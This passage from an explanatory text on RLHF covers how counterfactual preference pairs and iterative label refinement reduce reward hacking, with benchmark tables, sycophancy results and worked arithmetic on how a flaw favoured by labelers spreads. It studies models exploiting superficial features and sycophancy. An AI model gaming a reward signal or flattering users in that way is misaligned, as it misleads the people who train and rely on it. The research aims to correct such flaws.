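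They then took existing human comparisons, left the chosen response unchanged, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add one of the suspected features while keeping its content as similar as possible. After filtering the pairs, they trained the reward model to keep preferring the original winner. The table shows scores on RewardHackBench, which tests whether reward models are misled by superficial features.

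| Reward model | Before | After the same amount of ordinary data | After counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

More than half of each gain also appeared with ordinary data, so the targeted pairs themselves added between 0.4 and 3.1 points. On the sycophancy part of the test, FsfairX improved from 68.6 to 72.4, but Skywork-Reward-V2 fell from 79.5 to 77.1.

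Developers who already know of a hidden flaw can correct for it by adding pairs in which a sound response beats a copy of similar quality with the flaw added. This takes far fewer comparisons than expert review, because nobody has to judge the flaw again. In the worked example, the flawed response wins 63 of the 90 relevant comparisons from the reference policy and the sound one wins 27, so adding 36 of these pairs would reduce the bonus for the flaw to zero. Offsetting the batch from the first optimized policy would take 86 pairs, and offsetting the batch from the second would take 199.

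Developers need pairs whose original winner lacks the flaw, because otherwise both responses end up with it. An optimized policy may produce fewer such pairs.

Developers also have to judge correctly that the feature is a flaw. One of the six suspected biases was adding precise ranges of uncertainty, which can make an answer look careful without improving it. But a well-founded range is useful, and a reward model that learns to penalize all such ranges might discourage honest statements of doubt. In He and colleagues' procedure, language models helped decide which features counted as biases, so the decision may reflect their blind spots.

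### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

Developers can also stop optimizing directly against labelers' preferences. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, use comparisons to repair demonstrations, the example responses from which a model learns before preference training. Each round has four steps:

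1. Developers split the demonstrations in half and train one model on each half.
2. Each model writes new responses to the prompts in the half it hasn't seen.
3. Labelers compare each new response with the existing demonstration.
4. Developers replace demonstrations that lost, up to a limit such as 15% of the dataset, and train a new model from the original pretrained one.

Ye and colleagues compared this with repeated DPO on mathematics, database code and safe instruction-following, using small language models as unreliable labelers. Refinement did better in all four settings. With unreliable comparisons, DPO needed a strong KL penalty to avoid overoptimization, which also kept the model from unlearning mistakes in its demonstrations. Replacing demonstrations without using comparisons made the model worse, so even unreliable labels were useful.

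A study with people gave similar results. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. Refinement improved the model over two rounds, while DPO with a weak penalty improved quickly and then leveled off. The results most resembled simulations with poor demonstrations and reliable comparisons, though, so the comparisons were probably fairly accurate. GPT-4o judged the final responses, and the researchers didn't test RLHF with a separate reward model.

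Refinement improves the data only if labelers choose the better response more than half the time, and a hidden flaw violates that condition. Suppose 5% of demonstrations and 5% of new responses have the flaw, all other responses are sound, and labelers again prefer the flawed response 70% of the time. With no limit on replacements, the share of flawed demonstrations after one round is

0.05² + 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.069

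or 6.9%. If each new model reproduces the flaw as often as its demonstrations contain it, the share reaches about 17% after four rounds. In the worked example, a single optimization against the reward model raised it to 34.5%. Refinement spreads the flaw more slowly because each comparison can replace only one demonstration, whereas the exponential in the RLHF formula multiplies the labelers' preference. Correcting the flaw still requires better judgments. Experts who chose the flawed response 20% of the time would reduce its share from 5% to about 2% in one round.
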